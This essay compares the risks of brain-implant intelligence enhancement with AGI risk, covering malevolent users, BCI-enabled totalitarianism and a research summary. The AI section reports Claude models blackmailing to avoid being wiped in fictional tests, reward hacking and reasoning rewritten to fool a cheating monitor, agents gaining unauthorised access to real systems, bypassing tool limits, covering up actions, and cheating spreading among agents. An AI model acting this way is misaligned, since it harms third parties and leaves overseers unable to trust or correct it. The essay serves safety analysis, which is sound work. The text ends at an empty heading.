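A device could work perfectly, leave its user's values unchanged and still cause a catastrophe if the user had terrible values to begin with. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, describe malevolence in terms of four overlapping traits: manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Everyone has these traits to some degree, and the worry is about people at the extreme. Althaus and Baumann point to Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who seem to have been at that extreme and were involved in some of history's worst atrocities. They concede that political instability and extremist ideologies may explain much of the harm.

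A standard checklist for psychopathy combines cruelty, manipulativeness and lack of guilt with impulsiveness and angry outbursts. Althaus and Baumann think that people with the first three traits but not the last two are probably more dangerous than people with all five, because impulsive psychopaths tend to get caught. An implant that improved planning and patience, which would benefit almost anyone else, could therefore turn a clumsy criminal into a strategic one. Writing about genetic enhancement, Althaus and Baumann conclude that extremely intelligent sadists and psychopaths "would pose risks that outweigh any plausible benefits".

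The people who volunteer for enhancement may not be typical either. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen lists every reason he can find to think that raising human intelligence would make an AI catastrophe more likely, including some he does not believe. People who ignore warnings about a risky procedure may be unusually reckless, overconfident or selfish. Enhanced people might turn against society if others persecuted them for being enhanced. They might also become more capable without becoming wiser, which he compares to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

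The obvious remedy is to choose carefully whom to enhance. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests looking for people with long careers spent helping others, a strong capacity for introspection, good reports from close friends and relatives, and involuntary signs of empathy in the face and body. Althaus and Baumann explain why this is difficult. The most dangerous people know they must hide what they are, and they may have charmed their friends or bribed them to lie. Interviews and questionnaires are easy to cheat. Brain scans that detect pleasure at the sight of suffering might be harder to fool, but would probably require much scientific progress. Researchers would also have to develop them by studying diagnosed psychopaths, who are not typical of those who escape diagnosis.

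Even an imperfect test would help. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidates are dangerously malevolent, and that screening catches eight of them while wrongly rejecting 5% of the others. About 942 candidates pass, including two dangerous ones. A group of ten chosen at random from those who pass has about a 2% chance of including at least one dangerous person, compared with nearly 10% without screening. But the two who got through would probably be the best liars of the original ten, so they would pose more risk than two chosen at random from the ten. *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence* argues that researchers have neglected such tests, which leaves room for easy improvements.

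Screening only works if someone can refuse the people who fail. Benson-Tilsen assumes that everyone would have access to enhancement, because he thinks restricting it would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught. However, he is mainly considering genetic methods, which will already be in use to prevent disease. Implants need a surgeon, a manufacturer and regular maintenance, and the providers of each can refuse people who fail screening, at least until many countries and companies offer implants.

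Another idea is to improve people's morals along with their intelligence. *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* warns that this could make some kinds of malicious people more dangerous, even if it made others less so. Someone prepared to kill for a moral cause, for example, might become more devoted to it.

Power can also corrupt people who were decent when they were tested. Their record of kindness comes from a time when they could not have got away with much, so it may be a poor guide to how they would behave with no equals. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* concedes that ordinary people are bad at keeping their values stable when newly powerful, and recommends enhancing people in groups so that no one develops alone. Benson-Tilsen warns that a close-knit group might come to share the same mistakes and stop checking one another's flaws, while the public trusted them too much.

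### An implant that learns the wrong thing

Any implant can malfunction, but one that keeps learning can also become good at something nobody wanted. If the simulated tissue proposed in the LessWrong series took part in planning, it might pick up planning habits. The series raises the worry that software that helps pursue goals may learn to pursue goals itself, and may then seek power or resources because these are useful for almost any goal.

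The author gives three reasons for reassurance. The software would be added to a mind that already has human-friendly values. The user could observe the software's workings far better than engineers can observe a large AI model's. The software would also learn from the brain's own reward system, which has already produced many kind people.

The last of these is weaker than it looks. The brain's reward system produces kind people when it receives ordinary signals from the world, but in the 1986 case it rewarded a woman for turning a dial. Software that could write to the brain might likewise find patterns of activity that register as success without improving the person's thinking, such as a feeling of understanding without any actual insight. This would not require hostile intent, since the software would only be repeating whatever had registered as success before.

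The user would have similar difficulty observing the software. Even if the model regularly converted its results back into biological activity, the user would be inspecting them with the same brain that the software was changing. The user might notice a crude interference, such as a sudden urge, but might mistake a slight bias in which ideas seemed promising for their own judgement.

No existing implant does part of anyone's reasoning, so there is no real evidence about this route. The speech implant that Card and colleagues studied constantly recalibrates itself, but it only reads from the brain. Some newer deep brain stimulators can record and stimulate at the same time, as Herz and colleagues note, so the hardware for a crude feedback loop exists. The danger would grow as the software took over more of the thinking, until the software itself counted as an AGI.

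### The claim that humans come "pre-aligned"

Yudkowsky now takes a much more favourable view of enhancement than he did in 2008. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, set out this view in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that AIs do not, and that the smartest people have the same basic prosocial motives as everyone else. They argue that modestly enhanced people would not pose a major "human alignment" problem, because such people would still have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as other humans.

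The claim holds only if the people are visibly altruistic to begin with, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. They would go only one or two steps beyond scientists like Albert Einstein and John von Neumann, so they would not have to keep their minds stable while becoming vast superintelligences. They would also need years or decades to work, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to shut down frontier AI development first. Even under these conditions, Yudkowsky and Soares consider it reasonable to worry that the enhanced group might seize power.

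These conditions address much of the danger. Slow, modest changes keep the brain closer to the range in which it is known to work, and they give other people time to notice derangement or drift. Choosing altruistic people lowers the chance of enhancing a malevolent one, if the selection works. But these conditions are hard to guarantee. A company selling implants would have a strong incentive to sell them quickly and to anyone who could pay, and a government in a race with another would be reluctant to take small steps. Yudkowsky and Soares are also thinking mainly of biotechnology, and describe a team of "genetically engineered supergeniuses". A person with unusual genes has no software in their head that could learn the wrong thing, so the claim only partly applies to BCIs.

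"Pre-aligned" is also only a generalization about people. Stalin had the same brain architecture as everyone else, and so does every undiagnosed psychopath. The average matters more than the exceptions for most purposes, but one exception who was far more capable than anyone else might be enough to cause a catastrophe. At the modest levels of enhancement that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, the others could probably still contain such a person.

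Yudkowsky's position differs from his 2008 chapter partly because his example changed. His main example in 2008 was a scanned person upgraded to superintelligence, and he said the danger of insanity grew with distance from the brain's natural design. A person slightly more intelligent than Einstein would be much closer to that design, so he can recommend this smaller enhancement without contradicting himself.

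The larger change is in his view of AI. In 2008 he saw it as an advantage of AI that engineers could design it for safety. He and Soares now say that AI companies grow systems nobody understands, and they hope that enhanced researchers could one day work out how to build one properly. He therefore ranks enhancement higher than he did largely because his opinion of AI has fallen. That may be a sound reason to prefer enhancement, but it doesn't make the human brain any harder to derange.

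### Does insight keep values stable?

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* goes further than Yudkowsky and Soares and aims to keep people safe well beyond a modest enhancement. It argues that AI is hard to align because training searches through far more possible designs than engineers can imagine, so they end up trying to steer something more powerful than themselves whose inner workings they cannot follow. A person, by contrast, can observe some of their own mental workings and correct them, and can do this better if they know how the brain produces motives and why those motives evolved. Since intelligence helps with that understanding, the paper argues that a device that raised both intelligence and introspection would make its user's values more stable as they became more capable.

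If this were true, it would remove the most worrying feature of enhancement, which is that danger seems to grow with ability. The idea has some merit, because people sometimes notice that they are rationalising and stop, and a cleverer person who understood the brain better might notice more often.

The 1986 case, however, suggests the opposite. The woman understood her problem well enough to beg for limits on her access to the device, but she still demanded it back. The post's author mentions the case as an example of a trap that minds can fall into, and adds that people with depression often want to enjoy life again and can't. In both examples, people recognize the problem but can't control it. The author answers that augmented people could modify the relevant circuits directly. But the same access would let them make the kind of change that caused the problem.

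Insight alone also does not make values good. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* argues that some malevolent people would change their urges if they could, but others endorse them on reflection and see empathy as a weakness. Greater introspection might help the first group become kinder, but it might also help the second protect their cruelty from remaining doubts. The post concedes that "there exist unkind people" and that any selection process still means trusting someone to be good.

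The author defines stable values as a person's tendency to carry out a pivotal act that secures a long period of reflection for humanity, while interfering as little as possible in human culture. Trusting someone to be stable in this sense means trusting them to use enormous power once, in the right way, and then leave everyone else free to decide what happens next, and many decent people have never faced a comparable test.

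A commenter on the post doubts that even real kindness would be enough. Without a specific commitment to the people now alive, kindness in a much more capable mind could turn into some form of utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about the greatest total welfare. The commenter thinks nearly every version of that view would justify diverting the matter and energy that existing people depend on to a better use. Or the person might come to care more about new people they could create than about existing people. The commenter would look for candidates who have kept promises that required sacrifice, without expecting a reward.

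The author replies that a mind grown out of kindness would probably not kill people for their atoms, since killing people is unkind. This is a fair point about kindness as most people understand it, but the objection is that this understanding might change. Even without enhancement, many thoughtful people have reasoned from ordinary compassion to conclusions that would alarm their neighbours. The author agrees that commitment matters but admits to having no principled way to select for it, and can name only Yudkowsky as a suitable candidate with much confidence.

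The commenter also doubts that any formula exists for becoming more capable safely, and suggests precautions instead. For example, a mind on a computer could leave an earlier version of itself running, with the power to examine the upgraded version and undo the change. A living brain cannot leave a copy behind, so the nearest equivalent would be to upgrade people in small steps and let colleagues who have not yet taken the latest step decide whether to reverse it. That would work only as long as the upgraded people stayed honest with those colleagues and surgeons or engineers could still undo the change.

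## How an AGI could become dangerous, and whether its starting point is worse

An augmented human starts with motives from evolution and upbringing, and the danger is that these are already bad or that something will corrupt them. The developers of an AGI would have to produce its motives themselves, and current methods give them only indirect control. A large AI model's aims, if it has any, are a by-product of its training. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of mostly human writing. Developers then train it on examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score (the reward) and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

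### How training can produce unwanted aims

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earned the score, which may not be the behavior the developers intended. Suppose they reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests. The model can pass by solving the problem, or by working out which answers the tests check for and returning those. Earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading is called reward hacking.

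Cheating on coding tests is a minor problem in itself, but it could grow into a general readiness to deceive the people who do the grading. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an experiment in which Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, found signs of this. Its researchers trained an experimental model on real coding tasks from Claude's development. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do so.

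Punishing a model for cheating can make matters worse by teaching it to hide the cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a monitor could detect cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, models under strong training pressure kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it, because reasoning that only looked honest also earned the reward.

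Aims can also generalise wrongly. A model may behave well in every situation its training covered and badly in a new one, because any finite set of examples is compatible with many different aims. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think something like this explains why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests. Nearly all the models' safety training consisted of ordinary chat, but the tests gave them tools and let them act on their own. Kutasov and colleagues believe the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story, and AIs in science fiction often behave badly. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which is some evidence for this explanation.

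The argument that either fault could threaten humanity, rather than just produce bad code, is that a faulty AI might seek power. A capable system with almost any long-term aim has a reason to acquire money, computing power and influence, and to resist being switched off, because these would help it achieve that aim. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of an AI that is told to maximise happiness and fills the universe with smiley faces, which would leave no room for people.

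The blackmail test illustrates this argument on a small scale. The model was assigned the goal of serving American interests, and it learned from emails that a man named Kyle was about to wipe it and was having an affair. In a typical bad response, the model treated survival only as a means to its goal. It reasoned that being decommissioned would stop it from serving the goal, called blackmail an ethical grey area, and decided to use the affair as leverage.

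This argument gives one reason an AGI might seek power, but other reasons may outweigh it. A system that cares only about finishing a short task has little use for large-scale power. Money and influence also help with most human aims, yet few people try to take over the world, partly because they couldn't and partly because they care about other things. An AGI would be dangerous in this way if it pursued long-term aims and did not care enough about anything that would hold it back.

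If an AGI did pursue such aims, its good behaviour would be hard to interpret, because a system that understood its own position would cooperate while it was too weak to win. Turchin and Denkenberger use Bostrom's term "treacherous turn" for the moment when an AI rebels against its creators.

### What AI systems did in 2026

No AI system is known to have attempted such a rebellion, but current systems sometimes go beyond the limits people set in pursuing a task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts cases of this into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to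 US government agencies.

According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, the tasks in the detailed examples were ordinary, such as searching the web and filling in forms. In most cases, Claude could not finish the task as instructed and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring. It also thinks clearer instructions about what was off limits might have prevented some of the failures.

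Claude did more serious things in tests of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. To test whether the models acted only because they believed this description, Anthropic's researchers edited one transcript (the record of everything a model reads and does during a run) to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. However, Anthropic found that the models never tried to do anything except solve the exercise, never concealed evidence and in some cases tried to stop.

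In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

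Most of this looks like recklessness in pursuit of an aim that people had assigned. That is less sinister than a secret plan, but a more capable system such as an AGI could do enormous damage while single-mindedly completing a legitimate task. AI systems also have not always been so open about what they did. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, an account of Anthropic's work on the inner workings of AI models, mentions attempts by AI systems to cover up disallowed actions.

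### Cheating that spreads among agents

These incidents each involved a single model, but companies increasingly run teams of AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to find out whether cheating spreads from one agent to another. He gave them programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade any special treatment of the tests and told agents to abort and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent therefore had to fail the test or report it.

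When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could read a shared record of one another's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be labelled "accepted". When given that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not receive the sentence.

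Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat helped, but only partly. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before the cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one.

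Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

It is unclear whether these agents had acquired a bad aim. They may have read the "accepted" label as permission, or just learned from the record how to pass. Their cheating also depended heavily on the record they could see. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents who continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.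 Vaid could not say whether the effect would last if accepted cheats ended up in the data used to train later models.

The results also varied between models. About four-fifths of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

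Some evidence of the same thing comes from outside the laboratory. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of agents in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread through a message board. An OpenAI agent in the swarm used exploits that others had suggested. The agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the board corrupted them.

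The most important result for AGI is that the same model, with no internal changes, went from rarely cheating to nearly always cheating because of what its teammates had done. Testing one copy alone could therefore give a badly misleading estimate of how thousands of copies would behave together. This matters for U, the chance that a dangerously capable technology turns unfriendly, because an AGI would probably exist in many copies.

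### How far good training carries over

Kutasov and colleagues tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing, sabotaging research or framing people in fictional dilemmas. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. A larger set of such examples, about 85 million tokens (short pieces of text), reduced it to about 1%.

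They got the same improvement from only 3 million tokens of a different kind of example, in which the user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. The researchers had Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without that step the rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Improvements of this kind also survived further reinforcement learning.

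These results are evidence that training can do more than suppress the particular misbehaviour it targets. Training on advice about other people's dilemmas affected how the model acted in its own, so it must have changed something more general than "don't blackmail Kyle". But training on examples that closely resembled the test reduced misbehaviour only on the test, not on separate audits, which is worse than useless if it convinces developers that they have solved the problem.

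Lindsey's update, seven months later, is less encouraging. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods generalise much further than others. They also say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. In July 2026, after substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, Anthropic published case studies of new failures, in which models altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human to act for them.

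An optimist about AGI can argue from this record that developers keep finding failures while systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe, and that their methods for correcting those failures are improving. A pessimist can answer that developers only correct the failures they find, and that a more capable system would be better at hiding them. The evidence from 2026 fits both views, because no system tested so far was capable enough to gain from a treacherous turn.

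### The case for starting with a human

The best reason to prefer starting from a human is that human kindness does not depend on anyone designing the right training. People care about their children and friends, feel guilt and want others to think well of them, and these motives have held up in billions of people in very different societies. Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned" on the If Anyone Builds It website, and argue that an AI's motives would differ enormously from a human's, even if it was trained to sound like a person. People would also find a modestly enhanced human far easier to understand than an AGI, because they could use themselves as a model.

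Some of the AI evidence supports them. After training Claude on its constitution, Kutasov and colleagues found that the model answered differently when asked what Claude believed than when asked what it believed itself. This difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. Together with the effect of changing the AI's name, this suggests that some of the good behaviour belongs to a character that the model plays and may stop playing. People also act out of character, especially when they are anonymous, but calling a decent person by another name does not usually make them more willing to commit blackmail.

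An AI also has no body and no childhood. A child learns that hitting hurts partly by being hit, and learns to care about other people while depending on them for everything. A language model is trained on millions of descriptions of pain and affection, but as far as anyone knows, it has never needed anybody. It may be possible to learn to care from descriptions alone. If it isn't, an AI could understand human values perfectly without caring about them.

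But human social motives do not always protect against misconduct. Vaid expected cheating to spread among agents partly because people break rules more often after seeing others do so, and language models learn from human writing. Cheating might spread through an augmented group in the same way.

### The case for starting with a machine

An AGI might start with values at least as good as a typical person's. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned. The post compares the idealised values of Claude 3 Opus with those of a median human, meaning roughly what each would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Evhub considers it a close call and would probably pick Claude. This is one person's judgement about a thought experiment, and the same post expresses great worry about future systems,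 but it suggests that the average person's values may not be a very high standard.

A stronger argument is that developers can retrain an AI or replay its situation with small changes, which nobody can do with a person, augmented or not. Kutasov and colleagues trained many versions of the same model, leaving out one step at a time to see which mattered. Anthropic could replay an incident with a few details changed to see whether Claude would do the same thing again.

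Developers can also retrain a model that fails. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Each attempt trained the faulty model for about half an hour on one processor. The best methods significantly reduced all ten faults, worked on tests that the agents had not trained against, and outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers. No comparable therapy exists for dishonest people. However, Anthropic notes that such tests are only proxies for real misbehaviour, and that nobody checked whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

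Researchers can also read some of what a model computes but does not write down. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words, and another copy to reconstruct the activity from that description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have captured much of the relevant information. The method revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so.

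That discovery also shows why good test results are limited reassurance, since a model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become better at recognising them. When researchers suppressed the internal signal associated with that recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Someone who saw only the original score would have thought the model was safe, but the researchers caught the problem because they could change the model's internal signals.

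Inspection is becoming more necessary and, in one respect, harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Reading a model's internal activity directly may make up for this, but nobody knows whether it would work on a mind that was more capable than its inspectors and wanted to mislead them.

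There is therefore more reason to expect good motives from an enhanced human, but bad motives would be easier to find and correct in an AI. If each were only slightly more capable than the most capable people alive, the human looks safer, because they would remain close to the range in which human motives are known to work. If each were far more capable, the comparison is much less clear. The enhanced brain would be far outside that range, with no earlier copy to restore, and the AI's developers would be relying on tests and tools that may fail at that level of ability. Someone who expects those tools to keep up with AI should favour the AI at that point, but someone who expects them to fail has little reason to favour either.

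### Why a shorter list of failures proves little

There are no strongly augmented humans, so there is no record of harm by them to compare with the record for AI. A simple count of failures would therefore make AI look far more dangerous than enhancement. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is one entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. Turchin and Denkenberger describe several dozen ways that AI could cause a global catastrophe, and think that some of the most serious are probably missing from their list.

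The number of known failures depends on how dangerous a technology is, how many chances it had to fail, and how hard people looked. The OECD entry mentions three organisations whose systems Claude entered. Anthropic had found those three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It later came across transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The known number of incidents rose from three to four because Anthropic examined more transcripts.

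The rate of four in 481 million also isn't the chance that Claude will do something dangerous, because most of those transcripts gave it no opportunity to break into anything. In the UK test, where it had both the opportunity and a hacking task, Claude took unsanctioned actions in about one run in five.

For augmented humans, even a perfect record would prove little at first. Suppose that ten people received a strong enhancement and none became dangerous. If each had independently had a 26% chance of becoming dangerous, all ten would still have turned out well about 5% of the time, so the record would be weak evidence against a risk as high as one in four. About 300 people would have to turn out well for a similar calculation to lower the upper limit on the risk to 1%, and that limit would apply only to the level of enhancement they had received and the years they had been observed. There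 are no such cases yet, so no level of risk can be ruled out this way.

Failures would also be harder to find in augmented people. An AI company can keep a transcript of nearly everything its models read and write, but a person can spend years planning something terrible without leaving a record. If few failures were known among augmented people, that might be partly because their thoughts are private.

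The lack of evidence about enhancement does not make it the greater danger either. The evidence on AI still has value, even though people have looked hard for it. Before AI agents were in wide use, researchers predicted that training would reward cheating and that systems would treat survival as a means to other goals. Both have since appeared in weak forms, which is a reason to take the predictions about AGI more seriously. The corresponding predictions about augmented minds have not been tested in this way.

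## How other people could take over or misuse either technology

An augmented human or an AGI could have good aims and still help cause a catastrophe if someone else took control. A government might take over a kind person's implant, and an AGI that always obeyed its owner would be only as safe as its owner. These cases fall under U, which includes the chance that a technology serves unfriendly people.

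There are two ways to misuse BCIs on a large scale. Someone could take control of the implants of a few strongly augmented people and exploit their intelligence, or put simpler implants into millions of ordinary people to keep them obedient. The second doesn't require enhancing anyone, and it has been discussed in more detail.

### A dictatorship that reads and changes feelings

Rafferty (2020) argues in *A new x-risk factor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that BCIs could make a dictatorship permanent. People can hide what they think, so a state that follows its citizens everywhere can still miss an official who despises the ruler but says nothing until the day of the coup. An implant that read both thoughts and emotions could show whom the official was angry with, and the police could arrest him before he had spoken to anyone.

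A device that also wrote to the brain could let the state punish a rebellious thought with pain the moment it occurred, or suppress anger at the government and stimulate affection for it. The state could also put the device in captured rebels and make them lead the police to their friends, so members of a resistance could never fully trust one another. A government that could adjust its citizens' feelings would not need violent crackdowns, which sometimes provoke the riots that bring a regime down.

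George Orwell and the economist Bryan Caplan both suggested that a totalitarian state would be most secure if it covered the whole world, because its subjects would then have no freer and richer country to envy. Rafferty thinks a state that used implants would not need to cover the world, because the implants would make envy impossible and nuclear weapons would deter invasion. Democracies would still collapse from time to time, as they always have. If no country could escape dictatorship once it fell into it, the number of dictatorships could only rise, even if nobody tried to conquer the world.

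The early steps are far beyond current technology. Rafferty cites experiments in which devices distinguished positive from negative emotions, or detected that people recognised something they could not consciously remember seeing. Detecting recognition is much easier than finding out what someone thinks of the government. Deep brain stimulation can change a patient's mood or self-restraint, but doctors cannot use it to make the patient love a particular politician.

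### Why it could be a catastrophe without any deaths

Rafferty (2021), a journal version of the argument, counts irreversible global totalitarianism as an existential risk even if it kills nobody, because it would permanently destroy much of what humanity could have become. A tyranny that lasted fifty years would also be terrible, but people could recover from it.

Society would also lose the ability to correct its mistakes. If slave-owning governments in 1700 had been able to permanently set how their subjects felt about slavery, an organised abolition movement might never have arisen. A regime with that power would preserve whatever its founders got wrong, including errors that nobody at the time could recognise.

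Some commenters on the 2020 post were less sure this would be so bad. One pointed out that happy people work better, so a pragmatic dictator might keep everyone happy constantly. Another asked whether a state to which everybody is loyal is really a dictatorship. Someone who thinks only happiness matters might prefer such a world to the present one. But the ruler could withdraw the happiness at any time, and the subjects could not find out whether they would have chosen this life for themselves. Anyone who thinks freedom or truth matters in its own right will consider the outcome a catastrophe.

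### Rafferty's estimate and the objections to it

Rafferty multiplied five chances to estimate the risk over the next 100 years, once with deliberately cautious figures and once with less cautious ones.

| Step | Cautious | Less cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Companies develop and popularise a sufficiently powerful BCI | 70% | 85% |
| Some country uses it to control its population | 30% | 70% |
| Totalitarianism of this kind spreads worldwide | 5% | 10% |
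| It reaches everyone | 90% | 95% |
| It lasts until humanity ends | 90% | 95% |
| **All five** | **about 0.9%** | **about 5.4%** |

The first step corresponds to B, the second roughly to U and the other three to N. Rafferty compared the cautious result with figures from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the existential risk over the same period at about 0.1% for nuclear war and 10% for AI. By these numbers, BCIs are almost ten times as dangerous as nuclear war and less than a tenth as dangerous as AI. Rafferty was only moderately confident that the estimate was within a factor of ten of the truth.

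Most of the gap between the two columns comes from the second and third steps, which rest on judgement about how governments behave. The first step has more evidence behind it, but that evidence is weaker now because AI has advanced much faster than implants. Rafferty assumed that powerful BCIs would be easier to build than AGI, and took 70% as a lower bound partly because the estimate in a 2011 survey was a 50% chance of AGI by 2100. If the chance of developing such a BCI were 10% and the other cautious figures stayed the same, the total would fall to about 0.12%.

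A commenter who had studied the subject at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute made a similar objection, arguing that AGI would probably come first because reading and controlling minds requires slow, difficult experiments on living brains. Complex thoughts are especially hard to read because each brain develops its own way of representing them. Engineers can learn how the optic nerve encodes images by showing someone pictures, but they have no comparable way to learn how a brain encodes disloyalty. Another commenter doubted that punishment would work reliably even with a good decoder, since the brain might learn to think forbidden thoughts in a form that the device did not recognise.

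Others questioned whether the regime would last. Dictators die or change their minds, and their successors may want something different. One commenter could not think of a successful revolt without defections from the elite, and a ruling group without implants could still split. Rafferty had already suggested that the rulers might implant one another, or alter their heirs to prevent betrayal. A nuclear war or a famine might also destroy the industry that maintains the implants without killing everyone.

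The commenter from Oxford thought the 5% figure for worldwide spread might be too low, because a totalitarian state would not have to conquer its rivals if it could outgrow them, for example by getting ahead in AI or in settling space. But the commenter also argued that free societies could use the technology to become permanent. Soldiers could swear to defend the constitution while an implant confirmed that they meant it, and leaders could prove to one another that they were not secretly breaking an arms treaty. If so, Rafferty's one-way slide into dictatorship would not be inevitable.

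### The security of implants and the law on brain data

A dictator can order manufacturers to provide access to people's implants, but criminals and foreign spies would have to break in. Earlier researchers, whom Rafferty summarises, worried mainly about harm to individuals, such as stolen passwords, blackmail, or pain inflicted through a medical device.

Laboratory work has shown that some of these worries are realistic. In 2012, Ivan Martinovic and colleagues showed volunteers images of banks, numbers and other things while a cheap headset recorded their brain activity from outside the skull. The recordings made private information, such as the volunteers' banks and PINs, somewhat easier to guess, though the guesses were still far from certain. In 2018, Eduard Marin and colleagues examined a widely used implanted brain stimulator and found that its wireless link had neither encryption nor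 any check on who was sending commands. Both weaknesses have known remedies, but replacing an implant requires surgery, so old flaws may remain in patients' implants for years.

An attacker who broke into a strongly augmented person's implant would gain little from crude control, which would more likely disable the person than recruit them. To redirect the person towards a different plan, the attacker would need to understand in detail how that person's brain represents its goals. The company that made the implant would be best placed to redirect someone this way, because it could study each user's signals for years and send updates that users expected and trusted. The altered person might sincerely believe that the new plan was their own.

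Laws on neural data mostly govern what companies may do with recordings. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American headset maker, to delete a former senator's brain data. In 2024, Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information covered by their consumer privacy laws. California's definition covers measurements of the nervous system but excludes information inferred from other sources, such as a mood guessed from someone's typing. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology.

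These protections help against a careless or greedy company, but much less against the danger Rafferty describes, because the two American laws regulate businesses, not the state, and a dictatorship can repeal any law it dislikes. Democracies also abandon restraints in emergencies. Rafferty's example is the bombing of civilians, which governments condemned as illegal shortly before the Second World War and practised on a huge scale by its end.

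### How people misuse AI now

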